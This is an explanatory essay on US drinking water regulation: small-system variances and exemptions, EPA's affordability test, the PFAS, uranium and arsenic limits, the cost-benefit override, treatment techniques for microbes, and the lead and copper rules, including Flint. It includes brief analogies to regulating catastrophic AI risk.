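An exemption gives a system more time to meet the same limit. A state can exempt a system of any size if compelling reasons, including cost, prevent it from complying on time. The state must also find that the delay poses no unreasonable risk to health and that better management or a merger can't reasonably solve the problem. Exemptions last up to three years. A system serving no more than 3,300 people can get three renewals of two years each, for a total of nine years. This is in addition to the two years that EPA or a state may already have allowed for construction.

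### A test that no rule has failed

Since 1998 EPA has treated a water bill as affordable if it takes no more than 2.5% of median household income. For each size class, it uses the system with the middle income and subtracts what households already pay for water:

room for a new rule = 2.5% of median household income − current yearly water bill

The 2006 notice put median income in the smallest class at $44,544 and the median water bill at $299:

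0.025 × 44,544 − 299 = about $815

A new rule could therefore add about $815 a year to the typical household's bill, nearly quadrupling it, and still count as affordable. The average costs in the table above are all far below that.

In 2002 Congress told EPA to review its affordability test because small communities were worried about the cost of removing arsenic. The EPA Science Advisory Board thought the threshold of 2.5% of median income was too high, since no rule had ever exceeded it and some small systems had struggled to pay. The National Drinking Water Advisory Council, which includes state and local officials and private groups, recommended judging each new rule separately, against a threshold of 1%.

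EPA's 2006 proposal would have ignored existing bills and compared the cost of each new rule with 0.25%, 0.50% or 0.75% of median income. EPA also asked whether to base the cost on a system larger than only 10% of those in its size class, instead of the median-sized one. The table compares the options with EPA's estimates of the yearly household cost of ion exchange, a treatment that can remove arsenic. The column for the 1998 test is calculated from the incomes and median bills in the notice.

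| People served | Room under the 1998 test | 0.25% | 0.50% | 0.75% | Cost in a median-sized system | Cost near the bottom of the class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25–500 | $815 | $110 | $220 | $330 | $200 | $540 |
| 501–3,300 | $728 | $100 | $200 | $310 | $54 | $72 |
| 3,301–10,000 | $776 | $110 | $210 | $320 | $35 | $40 |

For a treatment like this, even the lowest threshold would have allowed variances only for the smallest class of systems. If EPA had kept using the median-sized system, the 0.50% threshold would not have changed the result. EPA also considered letting states grant variances in economically struggling counties regardless of the national result. That option would have covered 4,249 small systems serving 1.9% of the population.

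In the proposal, EPA also suggested that a variance could allow contamination up to three times the enforceable limit, or 30 ppb for arsenic. It reasoned that the science behind a limit is often uncertain by a factor of ten or more. But under the straight-line assumption that EPA applies to most carcinogens, tripling the concentration triples the estimated risk.

EPA doesn't appear to have adopted any of its 2006 proposal. EPA's *Small Drinking Water System Variances*, a web page archived in January 2021, lists that proposal as the latest step, gives the 1998 method as the current one and states that variances "have not been available for states to issue". In November 2022 Humphreys still described the 2.5% test as current and reported that EPA had judged the technologies for every limit to be affordable. So more than 25 years after Congress created small-system variances, none had been issued.

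EPA considered small systems' costs when it used the cost-benefit override to set looser limits for arsenic and uranium, although the Act restricts the override where customers of large systems would gain from the stricter limit. These looser limits also apply to cities, whereas a variance would have helped only the systems that needed it.

### Small systems and the PFAS rule

The 2024 PFAS rule set the same limits for small systems as for large ones. EPA had proposed three years to comply but gave every system five. The National Law Review lists reduced initial testing for most small systems among the rule's other concessions.

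*EPA Finalizes PFAS Drinking Water Rule* (2024), a summary by ASDWA, the association of state drinking water regulators, notes that EPA did not let suppliers use point-of-use devices to comply. The industry standard for certifying the devices did not require them to reduce PFAS to 4 ppt. The exclusion matters most to the smallest systems. EPA estimates that the devices would cost 40% to 72% less per household than a central carbon plant for systems serving up to 500 people, which make up over 60% of the systems the rule covers. EPA expects certified devices to meet the limits eventually.

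The SBA Office of Advocacy had asked for extra time for small systems, according to its *EPA Proposes to Extend Deadlines and Revise Definitions for PFAS Drinking Water* (2026). EPA's proposed extension to April 2031 is instead an exemption open to systems of every size. Under EPA's *Extending the Compliance Deadline for the PFOA and PFOS Maximum Contaminant Levels* (2026), a system could get one by submitting its latest test results and statements that it meets the legal conditions. The exemption would be available in states that have not yet taken over enforcement of the PFAS rule. States have usually granted exemptions case by case, but EPA expects too many requests for that. Its cost analysis assumes that every system over the limits will apply.

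For the health condition, EPA proposes to treat two more years at levels below 12 ppt as a reasonable risk. The 12 ppt level is three times the limit, the same multiple as in the 2006 proposal, though EPA justifies it by comparison with state standards. A system with any result of 12 ppt or more would have to take two interim measures from a list of six, such as supplying filter jugs or bottled water. The list also includes public education and community outreach, but a system couldn't choose only those two.

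These conditions are fairly weak. A system at 11 ppt would not have to reduce its customers' exposure before 2031. Some of the jugs EPA would accept are certified only to bring PFOA and PFOS down to 70 ppt, although EPA believes most would do much better. Customers might not hear about the exemption for up to a year, whereas a supplier that breaches a limit must tell them within 30 days. Earthjustice, NRDC and the Southern Environmental Law Center (2026) strongly opposed the proposal in joint comments.

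EPA has evidence that many suppliers need more time. It says that the cost of construction materials for water equipment rose by over 20% between 2024 and 2025, and that there is a shortage of operators qualified to run advanced treatment. But a general extension does little for small systems in particular, because they would still compete with cities for the same engineers and equipment.

Small systems could also wait much longer. After the federal exemption, a state could add one year, and then up to six more for a system that serves no more than 3,300 people and needs financial help. Some of these systems might not have to meet the PFOA limit until April 2038, fourteen years after EPA issued it. The exemption rule was still a proposal when EPA updated its page on 8 October 2026.

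### Do small systems break the rules more often?

Small systems probably violate health-based standards more often than large ones, but the evidence is weak. Humphreys cites a 2021 EPA report in which about 3,400 of roughly 50,000 community systems, or 6.8%, had a health-based violation. Most of the violators were small, but 91% of community systems serve 10,000 people or fewer, so most violators would be small even if every system were equally likely to break a rule.

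A more useful but much older comparison comes from 1999, when EPA reported that systems serving 25 to 500 people were 50% more likely to have a violation than systems of other sizes. The gap may be different now, because the arsenic limit of 10 ppb and the PFAS limits came later and are expensive for small systems.

These counts come from enforcement records, not from independent tests of a sample of systems. EPA acknowledges that its database contains errors and misses some violations. The counts also don't show how many systems broke a rule because they couldn't afford treatment. EPA attributes most violations at small systems to ageing equipment, staff shortages and shrinking customer bases. A variance would lower the cost of treatment, but a system without a competent operator may not run the cheaper equipment properly either.

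### Two classes of tap water

The National Drinking Water Advisory Council opposed variances in principle. It warned that the "potential acceptance of lower water quality for disadvantaged communities is ethically troublesome". People in a poor village would drink water that could not legally be supplied in a city, often without being able to move or choose another supplier. The council also expected the application process to burden small systems and state regulators.

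The National Rural Water Association, which represents small and rural suppliers, dissented, arguing that the council's 1% threshold would be unaffordable for millions of poor families and that median income is a weak guide to what the poorest households can pay. It wanted EPA to list variance technologies for every eligible rule and let the states decide which systems needed them. It also accused the council of choosing a threshold that would spare EPA from developing a variance policy, even though Congress had required one.

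The association has a point, because refusing variances doesn't give everyone the same water. A village that can't pay for full treatment may break the law and install nothing, leaving its customers with untreated water. Under a variance, it would at least have to install the best treatment it could afford. If a plant that halves the arsenic costs $150 per household and one that meets the limit costs $500, requiring the second could leave people worse off, since the village might install neither.

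But a variance also reduces the pressure to find a permanent solution. The Science Advisory Board worried that variances could discourage small systems from merging. An exemption is better in this respect because it has an end date and leaves the limit unchanged, although nine years is a long time to drink water that doesn't meet the limit. A sensible compromise might be to allow variances only in the smallest size class and make each one expire unless the system shows it still has no affordable alternative.

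The case for leniency also depends on the fact that a failure at a small water system harms only its few customers. A small AI developer with a dangerous model could harm people everywhere, so a law on catastrophic AI risk would have much less reason to accept weaker safeguards from small firms.

### Subsidies and mergers

If taxpayers cover the extra cost, a village can have the same quality of water as a city without unaffordable bills. The 2021 infrastructure law provides money for this over five years. According to Morgan Lewis' *EPA Finalizes New Enforceable National Drinking Water Regulation* (2024), a law firm's summary, the law includes more than $11.7 billion in general funding for state drinking water funds, $4 billion through the same funds for emerging contaminants such as PFAS, and $5 billion in grants for such contaminants in small or disadvantaged communities.

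EPA expects the PFOA and PFOS limits to cost roughly $1.6 billion a year, so the $9 billion set aside for emerging contaminants would cover about five and a half years. Suppliers will have to keep replacing filter carbon and paying operators long after that. The systems in most trouble may also not get the money, because a system that is breaking the rules can't normally borrow from a state fund unless the loan would bring it into compliance and the owner agrees to any management changes the state considers necessary.

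Mergers address the underlying problem by spreading the cost over more households. Since 1980, the number of community systems has fallen by nearly 20% from about 62,000, while the number of people they serve has grown by about 30%. Some systems merged with neighbours, and others lost too many residents to count as public systems. Humphreys doesn't say how many closed because they couldn't afford to comply.

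The Act encourages mergers by suspending enforcement of a violation for two years once a state or EPA approves a plan to fix it through a merger. Systems too far apart to connect their pipes can share managers and operators instead. This saves on staff, but each system still needs its own treatment plant.

The National Rural Water Association objects that consolidation erodes local control. That is a loss for a town that runs its water system well, but it matters less for a mobile home park whose residents never had a say in how the owner ran the supply. A state can order a system that keeps breaking the rules to study a merger, but this part of the Act doesn't let the state force one.

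## Setting a limit looser than feasible when costs outweigh benefits

Since 1996, EPA has had the power to set a limit looser than the feasible one when the costs outweigh the benefits. It has used this cost-benefit override in two final rules, for uranium in December 2000 and for arsenic in January 2001. Both contaminants have a health goal of zero. In both cases, the outcome depended heavily on health effects that EPA couldn't value in dollars.

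### How the override works

1. EPA works out the feasible limit from what large water systems can afford.

2. It analyses the costs and benefits of that limit and of each alternative. The U.S. Code requires it to consider effects it can't quantify as well as those it can, along with the uncertainties and the extra cost and benefit of each alternative. If treatment also removes other contaminants, EPA can count that as a benefit. It must leave out anything that other rules would bring about anyway.

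3. When it proposes the rule, EPA publishes a finding on whether the benefits of the limit justify the costs.

4. If they don't, EPA "may" instead choose the limit that reduces the risk to health as far as possible at a cost the benefits justify.

The word "may" means that EPA can find the feasible limit too expensive for what it achieves and still adopt it. The Act also doesn't require EPA to choose the limit with the largest surplus of benefits over costs. Suppose one limit costs $10 million and brings $30 million in benefits, while a stricter one costs $50 million and brings $60 million. The looser limit has the larger surplus, but EPA could choose the stricter one because it prevents more harm and its total benefits still exceed its costs. The Act doesn't specify what EPA should do if no limit's benefits justify its costs, the situation EPA now faces with perchlorate.

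Congress barred EPA from using the override for *Cryptosporidium*, the parasite behind the Milwaukee outbreak, or for the limits on disinfectants and their by-products in the two rules that Congress ordered in 1996.

Another exception was meant to protect city dwellers. Small systems were expected to get variances, so their high costs would not weaken the limit for everyone else. Under this exception, EPA can't loosen the limit if the feasible limit would be worth its cost when counting only large systems and any others unlikely to get a small-system variance. This rule doesn't apply if the contaminant occurs almost exclusively in small systems eligible for variances. But the exception protects no one, because EPA has never made those variances available. All small systems are therefore unlikely to get one, so their costs stay in the comparison.

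Challengers can sue over the cost-benefit finding only as part of a challenge to the final rule, and a court can overturn the finding only if it is arbitrary and capricious. Judges applying that test ask whether the agency considered the relevant factors and explained itself reasonably, without redoing the cost-benefit analysis themselves.

### Uranium

EPA's *National Primary Drinking Water Regulations; Radionuclides; Final Rule* (2000) set the limit for uranium at 30 ppb, although the feasible limit was 20 ppb. The agency estimated the yearly effect of each step as follows.

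| Step | Cancers avoided | Extra cost | Extra benefit from fewer cancers | Extra systems affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit to 30 ppb | 0.8 | $54 million | $3 million | 500 |
| 30 ppb to 20 ppb | 0.2 | $39 million | $1 million | 290 |

The cancer benefits of either limit don't come close to covering its costs. The 30 ppb limit costs about $68 million for each cancer avoided. EPA defended it because uranium also damages the kidneys, an effect the agency could not put a dollar value on. Congress had in any case ordered EPA to regulate uranium.

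From a study of rats, EPA had calculated that people could drink water with 20 ppb of uranium for a lifetime without appreciable risk to their kidneys, but it set the limit at 30 ppb. It defended the higher limit by arguing that its calculation already included a hundredfold safety factor, and that people who drank water with much more uranium had shown nothing worse than slightly raised protein in their urine. It saw no predictable difference in harm between 20 and 30 ppb. That is a reasonable reading of thin data, but it means that kidney damage was the main reason for having a limit and yet counted for almost nothing as a reason to make the limit slightly stricter.

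The D.C. Circuit upheld the rule in 2003. Water & Wastes Digest's *Court Upholds U.S. EPA's Radionuclide Rules* took the decision as a sign of how hard it is to challenge EPA's drinking water limits.

### Arsenic at 3, 5, 10 and 20 ppb

EPA proposed an arsenic limit of 5 ppb in June 2000 and asked for comment on 3, 10 and 20 ppb. Seven months later, EPA's *National Primary Drinking Water Regulations; Arsenic and Clarifications to Compliance* (2001) set the limit at 10 ppb.

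EPA estimated the number of cancers avoided using data from villages in Taiwan where the well water contained far more arsenic than American tap water does. It gave a range because it was unsure how to apply those results to Americans. The villagers also took in arsenic from their food and cooking water. If that arsenic caused some of their cancers, a given amount in drinking water is less dangerous than it seems. Only EPA's lower estimates account for this.

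EPA then assumed that 88% of lung cancers and 26% of bladder cancers would be fatal, and valued each death avoided at $6.1 million. This figure, the value of a statistical life, comes from studies of how much extra pay workers get for dangerous jobs. If workers accept $610 a year for an added 1 in 10,000 chance of being killed, then 10,000 of them together accept $6.1 million for one expected death. EPA had no figure for non-fatal cancers, so it used the $607,000 value for avoiding a case of chronic bronchitis.

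At 10 ppb, the lower estimate is 21.3 deaths and 16.1 non-fatal cancers avoided each year:

21.3 × $6.1 million + 16.1 × $0.607 million = about $140 million

The table gives EPA's results for all four limits, in millions of 1999 dollars a year, with costs at a 3% discount rate. The last two columns compare each limit with the next looser one, which for 20 ppb is the old limit of 50 ppb.

| Limit | Cancers avoided | Total cost | Total benefit | Extra cost | Extra benefit |
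|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 ppb | 19.0–19.8 | 66.8 | 66.2–75.3 | 66.8 | 66.2–75.3 |
| 10 ppb | 37.4–55.7 | 180.4 | 139.6–197.7 | 113.6 | 73.4–122.4 |
| 5 ppb | 51.1–100.2 | 414.8 | 191.1–355.6 | 234.4 | 51.5–157.9 |
| 3 ppb | 57.2–138.3 | 697.8 | 213.8–490.9 | 283.0 | 22.7–135.4 |

Average costs make the strictest limits look more cost-effective than they are, because they combine cheap early reductions with expensive later ones. At 3 ppb, the average cost per cancer avoided is between $5.0 million and $12.2 million, but for the last step alone, from 5 ppb to 3 ppb, it is between $7 million and $46 million.

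On these figures, costs exceed benefits at 3 ppb and 5 ppb even on the upper estimate of benefits. The choice between 10 ppb and 20 ppb is much closer. The net result ranges from a loss of $40.8 million to a gain of $17.3 million at 10 ppb, and from a loss of $0.6 million to a gain of $8.5 million at 20 ppb, so 20 ppb is better at the midpoint. EPA refused to name a best estimate within the range. It chose 10 ppb because that limit was clearly more protective, and because arsenic may also cause skin, kidney, liver and prostate cancer, heart disease and other illnesses that it hadn't valued in dollars. The Act's wording supports this choice, since it requires EPA to maximise the reduction in risk rather than benefits minus costs.

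Some of EPA's other reasons were weaker. It wrote that the remaining cancer risk at 10 ppb would fall within its usual target of no more than 1 in 10,000, but its own estimates of the average risk to the exposed population ranged from 0.6 to 3 in 10,000, so only the lower estimates met the target. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Arsenic in Drinking Water*, many utilities thought EPA had greatly underestimated the costs. EPA acknowledged that they might be up to 22% higher, which could bring the cost of the 10 ppb limit to about $220 million, more than the upper estimate of its benefits.

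The decision also had a downside for people in cities. In systems serving between 100,000 and a million people, households whose supplier needed new treatment would have paid an average of about $25 a year for the 3 ppb limit, and many of them might have thought it worth the money.

### Suspension and retention

The arsenic rule appeared in the Federal Register on 22 January 2001, two days after George W. Bush became president. The new administration postponed the rule's effective date by 60 days in March, and in May EPA delayed it again, to February 2002. In July EPA reopened the choice among the same four limits.

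EPA asked three expert panels to review the science, the costs and the benefits. The National Research Council, part of the National Academies, reviewed the cancer evidence and found that the risks were higher than EPA had estimated. This weakened the case for relaxing the limit and raised the question of whether 10 ppb was strict enough. On 31 October 2001 EPA announced that it would keep 10 ppb. Its Administrator, Christine Todd Whitman, said this level protected health and "ensures that the cost of the standard is achievable". Whether the cost is achievable is closer to the feasibility test, which 3 ppb had already passed, than to the override's test of whether costs outweigh benefits.

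Nebraska challenged the rule in the D.C. Circuit, arguing that Congress had no constitutional power to regulate local water supplies in this way. The court rejected that argument in 2003 without having to decide whether EPA's cost-benefit calculations were sound.

### Can the arithmetic decide anything?

Sunstein (2002), a legal scholar and prominent supporter of cost-benefit analysis, worked through the calculation in *The Arithmetic of Arsenic*. He found that reasonable assumptions could put the lives saved each year anywhere from 0 to 112, and the benefits anywhere from $0 to $560 million. EPA's estimate of the cost falls well inside that range of benefits. Sunstein concluded that there was no obviously right decision, and that courts should defer to the agency when the science is this uncertain. He also wanted agencies to identify who gains and who loses from a rule, especially among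 the poor, and to have the power to issue more targeted regulations.

The estimated benefits of an arsenic limit depend heavily on whether they are discounted for delay. Cancer usually appears years after exposure, and economists discount benefits that arrive late. EPA's Science Advisory Board recommended doing this in the main analysis, but EPA put the discounted figures in a separate test because nobody knew how long arsenic takes to cause cancer. With a 20-year delay and a 7% discount rate, the value of an avoided death falls from $6.1 million to about $1.6 million, and the benefit of preventing deaths at 10 ppb falls from $130–182 million to $34–48 million. EPA's concern about the missing evidence was reasonable, but its main figures assumed that the benefits would arrive immediately, which EPA itself admitted was unlikely.

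Other adjustments would raise the total. EPA cited research suggesting that people might pay twice as much to avoid a death from cancer as to avoid a sudden death at work, the kind of death on which the $6.1 million figure is based. Putting a dollar value on even a few of the omitted illnesses would also raise the total.

Critics of the method see these as reasons to abandon it. Heinzerling and Ackerman, in *Pricing the Priceless*, object to putting any price on life and health. Using bronchitis as a stand-in for cancer illustrates their concern, because it produces a precise-looking figure for something nobody had measured. The Center for Progressive Reform's *Fiddling While Rome Burns* calls Sunstein's article "a veritable how-to manual" for manipulating the figures, and argues that elaborate calculations delay rules that would save lives.

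The critics are right that the analysis could not choose between 10 ppb and 20 ppb. EPA made that choice on other grounds and should have said so plainly. But the analysis was still useful because it showed how quickly costs rose below 10 ppb and forced EPA to publish assumptions that outsiders could challenge. Someone who prefers 3 ppb can calculate from the table that the unpriced benefits would have to be worth at least $207 million a year to justify it.

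EPA rejected a 3 ppb limit for arsenic that would have cost no more than about $12 million per cancer avoided, six weeks after it accepted a uranium limit that cost about $68 million per cancer avoided. Uranium also causes kidney damage, which EPA had not priced, and this may explain the difference. But arsenic had many unpriced effects too. The override constrains EPA very little when the agency can give such effects as much or as little weight as it likes.

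A similar test would constrain a regulator of catastrophic AI risk even less. A safeguard that cost $1 billion a year and might prevent a disaster valued at $10 trillion would break even if it lowered the yearly chance of disaster by 1 in 10,000. If credible experts put the reduction anywhere between 1 in 1 million and 1 in 100, the benefit would lie between $10 million and $100 billion a year. EPA's range for arsenic was narrow by comparison, and the agency had data on people who had drunk contaminated water.

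### New evidence on arsenic

In January 2025 the agency finished a new assessment of the chemical's toxicity, EPA's *IRIS Toxicological Review of Inorganic Arsenic* (2025). As Meyers, Griffin and Lynch (2025), in *Inorganic Arsenic Human Health Toxicity Update*, explain, it raised the slope that relates dose to cancer risk from 1.5 to 32 per milligram per kilogram a day. For a 70-kilogram adult who drinks two litres a day of water at the current limit, the calculation is:

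dose = 0.01 × 2 ÷ 70 = 0.00029 milligrams per kilogram a day

risk = 32 × 0.00029 = 0.009, or about 9 in 1,000 over a lifetime

This is about 90 times the upper end of EPA's usual target range. In 2001, EPA had estimated that the risk at 10 ppb was no more than about 6 in 10,000, even for people with unusually high exposure.

The new slope could reverse the cost-benefit finding. Suppliers have already paid to reach 10 ppb, so the relevant comparison is now between 10 ppb and 3 ppb. On the 2001 figures, that reduction would cost $517 million a year and bring benefits of $74 million to $293 million. If benefits rise in proportion to the risk, they would match the costs if the risk estimate were about two to seven times higher. The slope rose about twentyfold, but that increase can't be applied directly to the 2001 benefits, because the old slope came from skin cancer and EPA based those benefits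 on separate estimates for bladder and lung cancer. EPA would also have to update the costs. Even so, 10 ppb looks much harder to defend than it did in 2001.

EPA decided not to revise the arsenic limit in its 2024 review because it was still working on the health assessment. That October, the Science Advisory Board generally supported the draft assessment, despite objections from industry and some panel members. Inside EPA's *SAB Backs EPA's Novel Draft IRIS Arsenic Assessment Amid Concerns* (2024) reported that the final version was expected to lead to tougher drinking water standards. EPA doesn't appear to have proposed a tougher standard since, and its next review isn't due until 2030.

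### The finding on PFAS

EPA found that the benefits of the 2024 PFAS rule justified its costs, so it could not use the override, and the limits for PFOA and PFOS stayed at the feasible level of 4 ppt. The benefits EPA could price barely exceeded the costs, but the Act doesn't require priced benefits to exceed costs. For uranium, EPA had accepted a limit whose costs exceeded its priced benefits by about $50 million a year because of a single unpriced effect, and the PFAS rule had several unpriced effects.

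One weakness of the cost-benefit finding is that its totals combine six chemicals, while the Act calls for an analysis of each limit under consideration. A large benefit from controlling one chemical could hide a poor return on another. Water utilities and industry groups are challenging the rule in *American Water Works Association v. EPA*. According to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program, EPA said in 2025 that it would keep defending the PFOA and PFOS limits, and the D.C. Circuit heard oral argument on 18 September 2026.

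To win on this point, the challengers must convince the judges that the finding was arbitrary, which is difficult when so much of it rests on judgment about effects with no dollar value assigned. Even a victory would not entitle them to a looser limit. If EPA redid the analysis and found that the costs were too high, it could loosen the 4 ppt limit but would not have to.

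## Required treatment in place of a numeric limit: lead, copper and microbes

Where measuring a contaminant isn't feasible, paragraph (b)(7) of the Act's standard-setting section lets EPA require a treatment technique instead of a numeric limit. EPA must choose techniques that would prevent known or anticipated harm to health "to the extent feasible". A supplier that fails to carry out the treatment breaks the law, whatever its water contains.

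A supplier needs a variance to use a different treatment, whereas under a numeric limit it could choose its own. EPA must still publish an analysis of costs and benefits, but it probably can't use the cost-benefit override to weaken most required treatments. The override refers only to numeric limits, except for a clause that extends it to groundwater disinfection.

EPA has used paragraph (b)(7) mainly for microbes, which it suits well, and for lead and copper, where it has worked much less well.

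### Removing microbes that nobody can count

EPA's health goal is zero for viruses and for the parasites *Giardia* and *Cryptosporidium*. Laboratories can count parasites in a dirty river, but treated water contains so few that a test will nearly always miss them. EPA therefore requires suppliers to remove or kill a set share of the organisms. It expresses the share as a "log removal", which counts how many times the treatment divides the number of organisms by ten:

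log removal = log₁₀(organisms before treatment ÷ organisms after treatment)

| Log removal | Share removed or killed | Left from 1 million | Where EPA requires it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 99% | 10,000 | *Cryptosporidium*, minimum for filtered river and lake water |
| 3 | 99.9% | 1,000 | *Giardia* |
| 4 | 99.99% | 100 | Viruses |
| 5 | 99.999% | 10 | *Cryptosporidium*, when the source is heavily contaminated |

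The last row comes from a 2006 rule and applies to filtered systems whose source water averages between one and three *Cryptosporidium* organisms per litre. If the source has one per litre, the treated water should have one in every 100,000 litres. About one in 10,000 ten-litre samples would contain an organism. Yet a million people who each drink two litres a day would swallow about 7,300 organisms a year, though many would be dead or harmless. The treated water therefore doesn't meet the goal of zero, and no practical amount of testing at the tap would measure the shortfall.

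Suppliers instead monitor the treatment. They measure how cloudy the filtered water is, how much disinfectant it contains and how long the disinfectant is in contact with the water. Earlier trials have established how many organisms a plant removes or kills when these readings are in the right range. A regulator can therefore act on a bad reading the same day, without showing that anyone fell ill.

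Good readings protect people only if the trials covered the right hazard. In 1993 Milwaukee's treated water stayed within the quality limits then in force while *Cryptosporidium* passed through the filters. A law requiring AI developers to follow set safety procedures would have the same weakness.

Portland, Oregon, and New York City challenged the 2006 rule. Portland drew unfiltered water from a protected forest and objected to treating it for *Cryptosporidium*, a parasite it rarely found there. Both cities objected to having to cover their open reservoirs of treated water or treat the water again as it left. In *City of Portland v. EPA* (2007), the D.C. Circuit upheld the rule. The cities had attacked EPA's cost-benefit analysis, but the override doesn't apply to *Cryptosporidium*, so a better analysis would not have helped them.

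Oregon later gave Portland a variance after a year of intensive testing found no *Cryptosporidium* in the source water. Further testing found some in 2017, and the state revoked the variance. Portland is now building a filtration plant. The variance was reasonable given the evidence at the time, but the later detection shows how little reassurance a run of clean samples can give about a rare hazard.

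### Why lead has no numeric limit

Most of the lead in tap water dissolves or flakes off from household plumbing and from lead service lines, the pipes that connect a water main to a building. NRDC's *Final Brief of Respondent-Intervenors* (2026), filed in the current litigation over lead, cites EPA modelling in which drinking water accounts for up to 80% of a bottle-fed baby's exposure. EPA set the health goal at zero in 1991 because it found no clear threshold for some of lead's effects on children and considered lead a probable carcinogen.

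Nearly all of the lead enters the water after it leaves the treatment plant, so a limit there would miss it. A limit at the tap would cover this lead, but levels vary from house to house. Two neighbours with the same supplier can have very different levels if only one has a lead pipe. Even in one kitchen, the level changes with how long the water has been standing and whether a flake of lead has come loose.

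Any competent laboratory can measure lead, and NRDC argued in court that EPA therefore had no right to use a treatment technique. In *American Water Works Association v. EPA* (1994), the D.C. Circuit sided with the agency. EPA had read "feasible" to mean achievable in a way that fits the purposes of the Act. It argued that an enforceable limit at the tap would push suppliers into aggressive corrosion treatment, which could raise the levels of other contaminants. The judges found the word ambiguous and accepted EPA's reading as reasonable.

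The practical concern was real, but the reading stretches the text, under which the test is whether anyone can feasibly "ascertain the level" of a contaminant. The European Union does set a numeric limit for lead at the tap, currently 10 ppb, although it makes allowances for pipes that householders own.

### The action level

EPA's 1991 rule replaced an old limit of 50 ppb with four duties: controlling corrosion, treating the source water where necessary, educating the public and replacing lead pipes. Corrosion control usually means making the water less acidic or adding a phosphate that forms a protective coating inside the pipes. Systems serving more than 50,000 people generally had to control corrosion whatever their test results, while for smaller systems the duty depended on sampling.

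Suppliers took samples from homes likely to have high lead levels, after the water had stood in the pipes for at least six hours. The number of samples ranged from five in the smallest systems to 100 in the largest. Each supplier then ranked its results and found the 90th percentile, the value that 90% of samples did not exceed. The system had exceeded the action level if that value was more than 15 ppb for lead or 1.3 parts per million for copper. Copper's health goal is also 1.3 parts per million, because EPA recognises a safe level for it.

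Suppose a small system takes ten samples and finds these lead levels, in ppb:

2, 2, 3, 3, 4, 5, 6, 8, 14, 120

With ten samples, the 90th percentile is the ninth value, 14 ppb. The system has not exceeded the action level, even though one family's water has eight times that much lead. If the ninth value were 16, the system would have to start corrosion control and tell its customers about the risks of lead. It would break the law only if it failed to take those steps.

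EPA chose 15 ppb to indicate how well corrosion control was working, and did not derive it from health effects. People can easily mistake it for a safety limit, especially when a utility announces that its water "meets federal standards" for lead.

As a last resort, a system that still exceeded the action level after installing corrosion control had to replace 7% of its lead service lines each year, a pace that would remove them all in just over 14 years. It could stop once its results fell below the action level. It could also count a pipe as replaced, without digging it up, if samples from it contained no more than 15 ppb of lead.

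### Sampling tricks, Flint and slow replacement

The rule gave suppliers a strong reason to find low results. If the ninth value in the example above were 16 ppb, the system would exceed the action level. But if the supplier then tested ten more homes and got 2 ppb in each, the 90th percentile of the 20 samples would be the 18th value, 8 ppb. The system would no longer have to act, even though the water in the first ten homes would be no safer.

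In 2016 *The Guardian* reported that water suppliers in at least 33 cities in 17 states had used sampling methods that could hide lead, such as running the tap before the standing period or removing the filter screens that trap lead particles. EPA advised against several of these practices that year.

Flint, Michigan, is the best-known failure. In April 2014, the city began taking its water from the Flint River without adding corrosion control, which the federal rule required for a city of its size, nearly 100,000 residents. State regulators told the city to monitor the water for two six-month periods first. The official 90th percentile lead level was 6 ppb in the first period and 11 ppb in the second. The second figure would have been above 15 ppb if officials had not dropped two high results, one of them 104 ppb.

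Virginia Tech researchers tested water from 269 homes in Flint in 2015 and found a 90th percentile lead level of about 27 ppb. Mona Hanna-Attisha, a local paediatrician, and her colleagues found that the share of young children in the city with raised blood lead had risen from 2.4% to 4.9%. Flint returned to its old water supplier in October 2015.

Flint does not really show that required treatment fails, though it is often cited as proof. Anyone could have identified the missing corrosion control as a breach on the first day, without a blood test. The regulators misapplied the treatment duty and then relied on sampling, the weakest part of the rule. A numeric limit would not have helped much if officials had dropped the same two sample results.

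Slow pipe replacement is a stronger objection to the 1991 rule itself. According to NRDC's page on the current case, *American Water Works Association v. EPA (Lead and Copper Rule Improvements)*, systems below 15 ppb could leave their lead pipes in the ground, and millions stayed there. The action level also encouraged partial replacement. EPA had presumed that suppliers controlled the whole service line, but the 1994 ruling struck down that part of the rule because the agency had not given proper public notice of it. Under the amended rule, suppliers had to replace only the part they owned, though they had to offer to replace the rest. Cutting a lead pipe and leaving part of it in place can shake lead loose and increase the amount in the water.

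The 2021 rule, a revision that EPA finished at the end of the first Trump administration, required full replacement of lead service lines but allowed more than 33 years for it. NRDC reports that, by EPA's analysis, the rule would have removed only about 5% of those lines nationwide.

The 1991 rule still did some good despite these failures. The Associated Press reported in the Daily Herald's *Trump administration to stand by tough Biden-era mandates to replace lead pipes* that the older rules had significantly reduced lead in water.

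### The 2024 rule

Under a rule EPA issued in October 2024, suppliers must now replace the lead service lines they control whatever their test results, along with some other pipes that can absorb lead and release it again. Most have ten years from 1 November 2027 to finish, but some cities with very many lead pipes have longer. The action level falls to 10 ppb on the same date, so the system with a ninth value of 14 would then have to act. A system that repeatedly exceeds the new level must also make water filters available to its customers.

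The rule also makes sampling harder to manipulate. In a home with a lead service line, the supplier must test both the first and the fifth litre from the tap and use the higher result. The first litre has mostly been standing in the household plumbing, while the fifth is more likely to have been in the service line.

EPA put the rule's yearly costs at $1.5 billion to $2 billion and its benefits at $13.5 billion to $25.1 billion, a far wider margin than for PFAS or arsenic. It estimated that the rule would prevent up to 1,483 deaths from heart disease each year, save up to 199,775 IQ points, and protect up to 903,341 infants a year from low birth weight. Only about 300,000 babies with low birth weight are born in the United States each year, so the last figure presumably includes every infant whose expected weight would rise, even those who would have been a healthy weight anyway.

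It is uncertain how much work the rule requires. The Biden administration estimated that the country had about 9 million lead service lines, and the Trump administration now estimates roughly 4 million. The Associated Press attributed the drop to changes in method, including an assumption that communities that submitted no data had no lead pipes. That assumption probably makes the new figure too low, although the revision also corrected some implausible state totals. Fewer pipes would mean lower costs and smaller benefits, and would make the ten-year deadline easier to meet.

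### The challenge in the D.C. Circuit

The American Water Works Association (AWWA) asked the D.C. Circuit to strike down the rule in December 2024. The Environmental Policy Innovation Center's *EPA Is Right To Defend the Lead and Copper Rule Improvements* identifies the challenge's two main targets as the ten-year deadline and the duty to replace pipes on private property. The association doesn't oppose removing lead pipes in principle, and in 2017 it called for "the complete removal of lead service lines".

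AWWA objects to the deadline, arguing that utilities can't find enough workers and have other expensive repairs to make at the same time. EPA responds that it studied data from dozens of utilities and found that the vast majority could finish in ten years or less. Newark, New Jersey, replaced about 23,000 lead service lines in under three years, though it had generous public financing and was responding to a political emergency. Its success doesn't show that thousands of utilities can all finish on time while competing for the same contractors. But the extra time for cities with the most pipes to replace answers part of the objection.

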